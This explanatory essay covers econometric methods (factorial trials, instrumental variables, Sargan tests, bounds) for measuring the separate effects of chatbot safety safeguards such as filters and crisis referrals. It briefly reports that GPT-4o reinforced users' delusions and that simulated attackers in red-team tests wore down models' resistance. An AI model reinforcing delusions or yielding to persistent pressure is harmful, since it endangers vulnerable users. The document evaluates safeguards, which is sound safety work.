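*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) uses this four-part layout, although its factors are the model (GPT-4o or GPT-5) and the route of access (API or app), not single safeguards. In each combination, an AI model played a user drawn to conspiracies or delusions in 14 conversations. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in the app. GPT-5 showed more in the app, but the difference was smaller. The app's effect therefore has opposite signs for the two models, and an average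 would not describe either one.

GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4o through both routes, the opposite of the Center's ranking, so testing through the API can't fully explain the Center's result. The subjects and conversation lengths also differed. Timing may matter too, since Kirgis and colleagues found that the behavior of one API model reversed completely within two months. A provider should therefore run all four arms at the same time.

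### When users decline a safeguard

The simple arithmetic works if every account uses exactly the safeguards the provider assigns. If users can decline, the provider has randomized only the offers. *Interacting Treatments With Endogenous Takeup* (Kormos, Lieli and Huber, 2025) studies what an instrumental-variable estimate measures in this case, when the two random offers are the instruments.

Suppose everyone accepts the referral message when offered it, and it lowers each user's harm by 1. The filter lowers harm by 2 for half of users and by 6 for the other half. Everyone accepts the filter when it is the only offer, but when both are offered, the users whose harm it would lower by 6 accept only the referral message. The two effects add up for each user, so the true interaction is zero.

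| Offer | Use of the safeguards | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | 20 |
| Filter only | Everyone uses the filter | 16 |
| Referral only | Everyone uses the referral message | 19 |
| Both | Everyone uses the referral message, half also use the filter | 18 |

The single offers give effects of −4 for the filter and −1 for the referral message. When the provider offers both, only half of accounts use the filter, so these effects predict harm of 20 − 2 − 1 = 17. Actual harm is 18. Attributing the extra 1 to the half of accounts that use both gives an interaction of 1 / 0.5 = +2. The extra harm arises because the users with the most to gain from the filter have dropped it, but the positive interaction makes the safeguards seem to interfere with each other.

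Kormos and colleagues call such users cross-defiers, because the offer of one treatment makes them reject the other. Joint compliers accept a treatment only if both are on offer. A couple might agree, for example, that one of them will take an antidepressant only if the other can attend a course about depression. Kormos and colleagues prove that if either kind of user is present, the estimated interaction generally combines the real interaction with differences in how much groups benefit. The estimate doesn't include those differences if nobody's choice about one treatment depends on the offer of the other, or if the effects are the same for everyone.

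Kormos and colleagues apply their analysis to a trial at a Canadian college that randomly offered first-year students tutoring, money for good grades, both or neither. Earlier work typically ruled out cross-defiers, but they need to include them to explain which students took up the offers.

If nobody can get a safeguard without an offer, comparing the "filter only" arm with the "neither" arm still gives the filter's average effect on those who accept it, here −4. Comparing harm across the arms also still gives the correct effect of the offers themselves.

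Kormos and colleagues calculate bounds for the interaction itself. In the example, the false +2 is the gap between the filter's average effect on users who keep it (−2) and on everyone who accepts it alone (−4). An analyst with good reason to think this gap is at most 0.5 could conclude that the true interaction is within 0.5 of the estimate. A provider can avoid the problem by turning safeguards on without letting users opt out, but many safeguards, including the Study Hours feature of ChatGPT for Teens, do let them.

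### Withholding safeguards and simulating users

A full factorial trial needs an arm with no safeguards. A provider that already has good reason to think a crisis referral works would struggle to justify withholding it from suicidal users. A trial is easier to justify when nobody knows whether a measure helps, or when the provider can't introduce it everywhere at once and could randomize who gets it first. The provider could also compare a new safeguard with the one it would replace, as OpenAI's matched pair suggests, so that every arm has some protection.

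The number of arms is a practical obstacle. Testing every combination of k safeguards takes 2^k arms, which is 32 for five safeguards and 1,024 for ten. A smaller design has one arm with the full bundle and, for each safeguard, one arm that lacks only that safeguard. Ten safeguards then need 11 arms, and no account loses more than one safeguard.

That design measures what each safeguard adds to all the others, which can be misleading when the safeguards overlap. In the table with two safeguards, it would give −3 for the filter and 0 for the referral message. A provider might then drop the referral message everywhere, including in places where the filter doesn't work. Two filters that catch the same messages would both appear useless, because removing either one alone changes nothing, even though removing both could cause serious harm.

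Tests with simulated users put nobody at risk and cost little. Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on outside computing services, though they ran the attacking model on their own hardware. But these tests measure what a chatbot writes, not what happens to users. The simulated attacker in Steel and colleagues' tests was persistent and knew how to wear down a model's resistance, unlike most people who ask a chatbot about self-harm. A simulated user also can't call a helpline, respond to a worried parent, or leave for another chatbot after a refusal, as Kireyev's results suggest some real users might. A safeguard that does well on test prompts could therefore do little for real users, and a parental alert could prevent serious harm without changing the chatbot's answer.

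## Checks and methods that recover the parts

An analyst who can't run a factorial trial can still check a bundled estimate for negative weights, and can sometimes estimate each component's effect from natural experiments alone. The simplest checks need only a few averages, but estimating the separate effects requires several instruments or strong assumptions about how users behave.

### Checking each component

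The analyst should first report the reduced form (+1 in the running example) next to the ratio, because the reduced form stays correct however the instrument changed the individual measures in the bundle.

The analyst can then regress each component on the instrument, as the first stage does with the total score. If the provider chose the accounts at random, the result is simply the average setting in accounts with the release minus the average in accounts without it. This difference is −1 for strictness and +3 for referral. The signs are opposite, so one component has a negative weight, and the ratio of the sizes, 3 to 1, is the threshold for a sign reversal.

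These component regressions don't use data on harm, so a provider could publish its average settings even if it refused to publish anything about dangerous conversations.

A release that lowers strictness for adults and raises it for teenagers might leave the average over all accounts unchanged, so the analyst should repeat the check for any groups that the provider treats differently. A table of group weights can also show why estimates differ. Słoczyński and colleagues estimate the effect of Medicaid on outpatient visits among 58 people from three-person households in the Oregon lottery data. Three ways of controlling for the survey wave give increases of 4.0, 2.8 and 2.3 visits in six months. The estimated effect is about 1 visit in the first wave, 6 in the second and 5 in the third, and the three methods give the first wave 35%, 60% and 72% of the weight. The sample is too small to reveal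 much about Medicaid, but the different weights explain all of the disagreement between the methods. An analyst of a bundle could publish a similar table with a row for each component.

Most outsiders can't do any of this because they lack deployment logs. For settings that users can't change, a dated record of each setting's old and new levels would be enough. Otherwise, outsiders could send the same test prompts from accounts with and without the release and count how often each safeguard appears. That would detect a missing hotline message but probably not a change to a parental alert that is rarely triggered.

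### Comparing two instruments

An analyst who has only the total score can look for a second instrument. Suppose the provider later sends randomly chosen accounts another release that raises strictness by two steps and referral by one. Harm falls by 8 + 1 = 9 and the score rises by 3, so the estimate is −3 per point, whereas the first release gave +0.5. Under proportional aggregation, the two estimates would agree in a large sample.

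The Sargan test checks whether such a disagreement is larger than chance would explain. The analyst estimates a single effect per point from both instruments together, multiplies it by each account's score, and subtracts the result from the account's outcome. If that single effect is right for both releases, the instruments should not predict what remains. The test statistic is the number of observations times the share of the remaining variance that the instruments explain. Here, no single effect b satisfies both 2b = 1 and 3b = −9, so with enough data the test will reject.

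Tsao and colleagues simulated how often the test detects unequal component effects. They fixed one component's effect at 2 and varied the other's, β₁, from −1 to 4 in steps of 0.1. For each value and each pair of instruments, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 observations. They ran the test at false-alarm rates of 1% and 50%, which are the shares of datasets in which it should reject equality when the effects are equal. The fourth column below gives the values that the instruments' estimates would approach in large samples at β₁ = −1, calculated from the component responses.

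| Instruments | Component responses | Correlation with the total | Estimands at β₁ = −1 | Detection of unequal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | (5, 3) and (4, 2) | 0.79 and 0.59 | 0.125 and 0 | Increases as the effects diverge |
| One strong, one weak | (5, 3) and (0.1, 0.2) | 0.98 and 0.04 | 0.125 and 1 | Very low at 1%, better at 50% |
| Both weak | (0.15, 0.1) and (0.08, 0.05) | 0.14 and 0.07 | 0.20 and 0.15 | Almost none at either rate |

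The middle row is the most worrying because the estimates from the two instruments can approach very different values, yet at the 1% rate the test still usually misses the difference. The last row is a less fair trial because the two weak instruments change the components in nearly the same proportions, leaving little difference to detect. But most of those datasets had a first-stage F-statistic of at least 10, so an analyst using the usual rule of thumb would not have identified the instruments as weak.

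Tsao and colleagues recommend using strong instruments and a high false-alarm rate. A 50% rate would be far too high for claiming a discovery, but it is reasonable for someone who wants to treat a pass as reassurance.

Even then, passing the test is weak evidence. With two equally scored components, the gap between the two estimates is the difference in the component effects times the difference in strictness's share of the score change. In the example, this is (−4 + 1) × (−0.5 − 0.67) = 3.5. The gap is zero if the components are equally effective, but also if both instruments changed them in the same proportions. Two waves of the first release would both give an estimate of +0.5, so they would pass the test however much data there was. Waves of a single release are probably the easiest second instrument to find, but they are useless for this purpose.

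Larger bundles can pass the check in other ways. Suppose break reminders, like referrals, lower harm by 1 per step. A release that raises strictness and either referrals or reminders by one step each gives an estimate of −2.5. The estimates agree even though strictness is four times as effective as either of the other measures.

A rejection is also ambiguous. Researchers often interpret it as a sign that an instrument is invalid, but Chow and Kasahara (2026) point out in *When Is GMM Actually LATE?* that if the instruments are valid, a rejection means only that they lead to different estimates. The estimates may differ because the components differ in effectiveness or because the instruments affect different people.

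### Solving for the component effects

An analyst who knows the component responses can go further and use the two releases to estimate both effects. Write b₁ for the unknown effect of a step of strictness and b₂ for that of a step of referral. The first release lowered strictness by one, raised referral by three and raised harm by 1. The second raised them by two and one and lowered harm by 9. Therefore

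−b₁ + 3b₂ = 1

2b₁ + b₂ = −9.

The first equation gives b₁ = 3b₂ − 1. Substituting this into the second gives 7b₂ = −7, so b₂ = −1 and b₁ = −4, the true effects. The calculation doesn't use the safeguard score, so the result no longer depends on how the analyst would have scored each measure. Two-stage least squares does the same thing when the analyst enters the components as separate treatments.

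The equations have a unique solution only if neither release is a scaled copy of the other. This is the rank condition. For two components, it requires

δ₁₁δ₂₂ − δ₁₂δ₂₁ ≠ 0,

where the first subscript is the release and the second is the component. Here the left side is (−1)(1) − (3)(2) = −7. If the second release had instead lowered strictness by two steps and raised referral by six, its equation would have been the first one doubled. The effects −4 and −1 would satisfy both equations, but so would +2 and +1, two harmful measures. With k components, the analyst needs at least k instruments that change them in sufficiently different ways.

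Nearly proportional releases are almost as bad. Suppose the second release lowers strictness by 1 and raises referral by 2.9, so that harm rises by 1.1. If sampling error raises the estimate of the first release's effect on harm from 1 to 1.1, the estimated effects of strictness and referral change from −4 and −1 to −1.1 and 0. With the original pair of releases, the same error changes them only to −4.01 and −0.97. An analyst therefore can't judge the design just by checking that each release strongly changes each setting.

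One release can sometimes provide both equations. *Regression Discontinuity Design with Multivalued Treatments* (2020) separates the effects of several treatments by using groups of people in which a single source of variation changes the treatments in different proportions. The earlier release that set strictness to 4 and referral to 6 everywhere did this in two countries that started from different levels. It changed strictness by −1 and referral by +3 in one country, and strictness by +2 and referral by +1 in the other. These changes are the coefficients in the two equations above.

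This works reliably only if each measure has the same effect in both countries. If better helplines changed the effect of a step of referral to −3 in the second country, harm there would fall by 11, and the solution would be about −4.9 for strictness and −1.3 for referral. The strictness estimate would be wrong even though its true effect is −4 in both countries. *Regression Discontinuity Design with Multivalued Treatments* finds that separating treatments this way requires negative as well as positive weights on the groups' effects, so differences between groups can distort the estimates.

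### When users choose their own safeguards

If the provider sets the levels and users can't change them, a release changes the levels in the same way for every account. Solving the equations then gives the average effect of each component, even if effects differ between users, provided that both releases went to random samples of the same population. Recovering these effects is harder when safeguards are optional. Suppose each account can use filter mode, referral mode or neither, and the provider randomly invites some users to use filter mode, invites others to use referral mode, and sends the rest no invitation.

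| Accounts | Share | No invitation | Invited to filter mode | Invited to referral mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's group | 10% | No mode | Filter mode | No mode |
| Ben's group | 10% | No mode | No mode | Referral mode |
| Carla's group | 10% | Filter mode | Filter mode | Referral mode |
| Everyone else | 70% | Any | The same | The same |

Referral mode lowers everyone's harm by 1. Filter mode lowers harm by 1 in Ana's group but by 6 in Carla's, whose members chose it without prompting, perhaps because they needed it more.

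The filter invitation lowers harm by 0.1 and moves 10% of accounts into filter mode, so the estimated effect of filter mode is −1. The referral invitation lowers harm by 0.1 in Ben's group but raises it by 0.5 in Carla's, a net rise of 0.4. It also moves 10% of accounts out of filter mode and 20% into referral mode, so

−0.1 × (−1) + 0.2b₂ = 0.4

and b₂ = +1.5. Referral mode appears harmful even though the analyst has an instrument for each mode and has estimated both effects together. The calculation assumes that Carla's group lost only the benefit that Ana's group got from the filter, and attributes the rest of the loss to referral mode.

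Bhuller and Sigstad (2022), in *2SLS with Multiple Treatments*, give the exact conditions for avoiding this when effects differ freely between people. They call the first average conditional monotonicity. Holding the other treatment's instrument fixed, an instrument must not, on average, move anyone out of its own treatment. The second, no cross effects, says that an instrument must not, on average, move anyone into or out of another treatment. (With more instruments than treatments, "instrument" here means the prediction of each treatment from all of them.)

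When each treatment has one on/off instrument, the conditions require each instrument to move people only from no treatment into its own treatment. Carla's group breaks this rule. Users follow it only if having no mode is always their first choice or next-best alternative, which is implausible for anyone who wants some kind of protection.

An analyst can test part of this by regressing each mode on both invitations. The referral invitation should not change the share of accounts in filter mode, but here it lowers that share by 10 percentage points. Bhuller and Sigstad recommend repeating such regressions in subgroups defined by characteristics recorded beforehand, because shifts that cancel out in the full sample may show up there. If users can combine the two modes, the combination counts as a third version, so the analyst needs at least three instruments.

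A study of Norwegian students solves the problem with better data. Kirkebøen, Leuven and Mogstad (2014), in *Field of Study, Earnings, and Self-Selection*, first show that a valid instrument for every field of study is not enough. Without further assumptions, the estimated payoff of science over teaching, say, is a mixture that includes payoffs from other pairs of fields. They list three ways out:

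- Assume that each field has the same payoff for everyone.
- Assume that an instrument for one field never affects whether anyone chooses another.
- Find out each person's next-best alternative, and assume that an instrument which doesn't move a person into its own field doesn't move them into a different one.

The third is possible in Norway because applicants rank up to 15 courses in a central system. The system goes through applicants in order of score and offers each one their highest-ranked course still available, so they have little reason to misreport their preferences. Kirkebøen and colleagues compare people just above and just below an admission cutoff who have the same next-best field. Choosing science instead of humanities almost triples early-career earnings, while choosing it instead of engineering or business makes little difference. Their data also reject the first two ways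 out.

Before sending any invitations, a chatbot provider could ask users which mode they would use without one. It could then analyze Carla's group separately and find that moving from filter mode to referral mode raises harm by 5. The estimates for the remaining users would be correct. Users' answers would be less reliable than the Norwegian rankings, though, because the answers would have no consequences for them.

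### Combining many instruments

When there are more instruments than effects to estimate, an analyst has to combine the instruments, and textbooks usually advise choosing the combination that gives the most precise estimate. The standard tool is the generalized method of moments (GMM), in which a weighting matrix determines how much each instrument counts. The choice of matrix changes only the precision if the treatment has one constant effect, but Chow and Kasahara show that it also changes what the analyst is estimating when effects differ.

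They consider several on/off instruments for one on/off treatment. For any fixed weighting matrix, the combined estimate approaches a sum of the single-instrument estimates, with shares that add up to one. Let γ_l be the covariance of instrument l with the treatment, γ the list of these covariances and W the matrix. Instrument l's share is

λ_l = γ_l (Wγ)_l / (γ′Wγ).

The share is negative when γ_l and (Wγ)_l have opposite signs. This can happen even if every instrument raises the treatment, because W may have negative entries linking different instruments.

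By the same arithmetic, shares of −0.5 on the first release (+0.5) and 1.5 on the second (−3) would give a combined estimate of −4.75, a larger benefit than either release or either safeguard provides. Swapping the shares would give +2.25. Chow and Kasahara find a similar problem in data on patent examiners. Their instruments record whether an examiner's leniency exceeds each of six cutoffs, and efficient weighting gives negative shares to the fourth and fifth instruments. The combined estimates are lower than all six single-instrument estimates.

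Shares can also change with the choice of estimator without turning negative. Chow and Kasahara reanalyze the small-class experiment Project STAR, treating each of 80 schools as a separate instrument. Two-stage least squares gives an effect on maths scores of 0.224 standard deviations, while three versions of efficient GMM give 0.205, 0.172 and 0.176. Efficient weighting tends to give less weight to schools where the effect varies a lot between pupils, because it treats that variation as noise.

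Chow and Kasahara instead propose estimating the effect separately with each instrument and averaging the results with non-negative weights chosen in advance. This removes negative shares on instruments, but it doesn't remove a negative weight on a component within one instrument's estimate. Giving the first release 90% of the weight and the second 10% would still produce +0.15.

### One instrument for several treatments

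*One Instrument, Many Treatments* (Angrist, Santos and Tecchio, 2025) shows how a single natural experiment can separate the effects of several treatments if the data record which treatment each person received and the analyst is willing to make assumptions that limit how people respond.

The earlier invitation to referral mode attracted 10% of accounts from no mode (newcomers) and 10% from filter mode (switchers). For each mode, the analyst compares invited with uninvited accounts on the share in that mode and the harm from accounts in that mode. Dividing the change in harm by the change in share gives the average harm among users who entered or left the mode because of the invitation. Users who would have been in that mode either way cancel out of both comparisons.

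Suppose the rates are 11 harmful conversations per 10,000 for users who moved from no mode, 7 for those who moved from filter mode and 10 for those who moved into referral mode. The estimated effect is then 10 − 11 = −1 for newcomers and 10 − 7 = +3 for switchers. The misleading pooled estimate of +2 combined these two effects.

The method needs two restrictions. One is that, for every mode, at least one of three groups must be empty: people the instrument moves into it, people the instrument moves out of it, and people who stay in it regardless. Angrist and colleagues call this in/out/stay. It holds here because the invitation moves nobody into filter mode or no mode, and nobody out of referral mode.

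The other restriction is that newcomers and switchers would have the same average harm in referral mode. The data give only one average for everyone who entered that mode, so the analyst must use it for both groups. If users who had chosen a filter were at higher risk, the method could fail badly.

| | Harm before | True harm in referral mode | True effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
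| Newcomers | 6 | 5 | −1 | 10 − 6 = +4 |
| Switchers | 12 | 15 | +3 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

Both estimates now have the wrong sign. This difference in risk is quite plausible for safety features, so an analyst should compare the two groups' earlier behavior before relying on the method.

Angrist and colleagues apply it to a scholarship that, like a bundle, may work through two channels. A Nebraska foundation randomly awarded grants to some of 6,845 applicants who wanted to attend four-year colleges. The grants reduced borrowing and led more students to complete a full course load at a four-year college in their first year, which the paper calls early engagement. A conventional estimate with low borrowing as the only treatment gives a 33-point rise in the share of students who earn a bachelor's degree.

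Angrist and colleagues separate the channels by assuming that a grant never increases borrowing, never reduces engagement, and increases engagement only for students whose borrowing it also reduces. Under these assumptions, the grant affects three groups of students.

| What the grant changed | Estimated share of applicants | Effect on earning a degree (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
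| Less borrowing and more engagement | 10.3% | +62.6 | 5.3 |
| Less borrowing, already engaged | 16.8% | +5.9 | 3.6 |
| Less borrowing, still not engaged | −2.5% | −22.8 | 28.1 |

Reducing debt alone seems to do little for students who would have engaged anyway. The 62.6 points measure the two changes together in a different group of students, so they don't isolate the effect of engagement.

The last row puts a group's share of applicants at −2.5%, which is impossible. With a standard error of 1 point, the negative share is hard to dismiss as chance, and Angrist and colleagues acknowledge that one of their assumptions may be wrong. Analysts of safeguards would benefit from the same check, which requires only the number of accounts in each combination of safeguards.

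### Bounds from limits on the effects

An analyst with one release, known component responses and no record of individual accounts can still narrow down the possibilities. The first release in the running example gives the equation

−b₁ + 3b₂ = 1, or b₂ = (1 + b₁) / 3.

Suppose the analyst has good reason to believe that neither measure increases harm and that each step of strictness lowers it by at most 5. Since b₂ can't be positive, b₁ must be −1 or lower. Under these assumptions, the same data that made safeguards look harmful imply that each step of strictness prevents between 1 and 5 harmful conversations per 10,000, and that referral prevents between 0 and 1.33.

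The same limits give ranges for a provider's plans.

| How the provider adds one point | Formula | Range | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a step of each | (4b₁ + 1) / 6 | −3.17 to −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Two steps of referral, one fewer of strictness | (2 − b₁) / 3 | +1 to +2.33 | +2 |

The ranges are wide, but they show whether each plan's effect is positive or negative. The analyst can advise the provider to raise both settings and not to trade the filter for more referrals.

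Most of this comes from the assumption that neither measure does harm. If each step of strictness could change harm by up to 5 in either direction, b₁ could be anywhere from −5 to +5 and b₂ from −1.33 to +2, and the data would not determine the sign of either effect. An analyst who suspects that users resent the helpline message can't simply assume that it does no harm. Sampling error also widens the ranges. If the confidence interval for the release's effect on harm ran from 0.4 to 1.6, the analyst could conclude only that strictness lowers harm by at least 0.4 per step.

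An outsider who doesn't know the component responses can still use the reduced form to estimate the least a release could have removed. If harm rose by 1, neither measure is harmful, and a step of either reduces harm by at most 5, then the release must have removed at least a fifth of a step in total across the two measures. The outsider could then reasonably ask the provider what it removed, or what else the release changed.

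### What providers should record

These checks need little data. For the two releases in the example, a provider would only have to publish this table, the number of accounts in each column, and the standard errors.

| | Before wider launch of release 1: accounts without it | Accounts with it | Before wider launch of release 2: accounts without it | Accounts with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average strictness | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
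| Average referral setting | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Harmful conversations per 10,000 | 20 | 21 | 21 | 12 |

An outsider could use the differences between these averages to calculate the weights, compare the two estimates, solve for both component effects and derive the bounds. The company would not have to share any individual conversations.

The averages are useful only if the provider also records some details that are hard to reconstruct later:

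- **How it chose the first accounts,** and whether it did so at random.
- **Every setting that changed,** with dates, including the safeguards it weakened or removed and any changes to defaults.
- **Settings as well as events,** because one safeguard can change how often another is triggered.
- **Combinations.** For optional safeguards, the provider should count how many accounts use each combination, with and without the invitation, and the harm in each.
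- **Users who leave.** Results should cover everyone the provider assigned to a release, including users who turned a safeguard off, and report how many closed their accounts.
- **A stable measure of harm.** If the filter that blocks messages also counts harmful conversations, changing its strictness will change the count even when users behave in the same way.

A provider can also plan its releases to make the components easier to separate. If it intends to change both settings twice, it could change mostly strictness the first time and mostly referral the second, withholding each release from a random group of accounts. Two identical releases would take almost as much effort but would give outsiders the same equation twice.

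Publishing exact filter levels might help people evade the filters. If so, the provider could give the levels to a regulator and publish only whether each setting and the total score went up or down. Readers could then identify a negative weight but not calculate its size.
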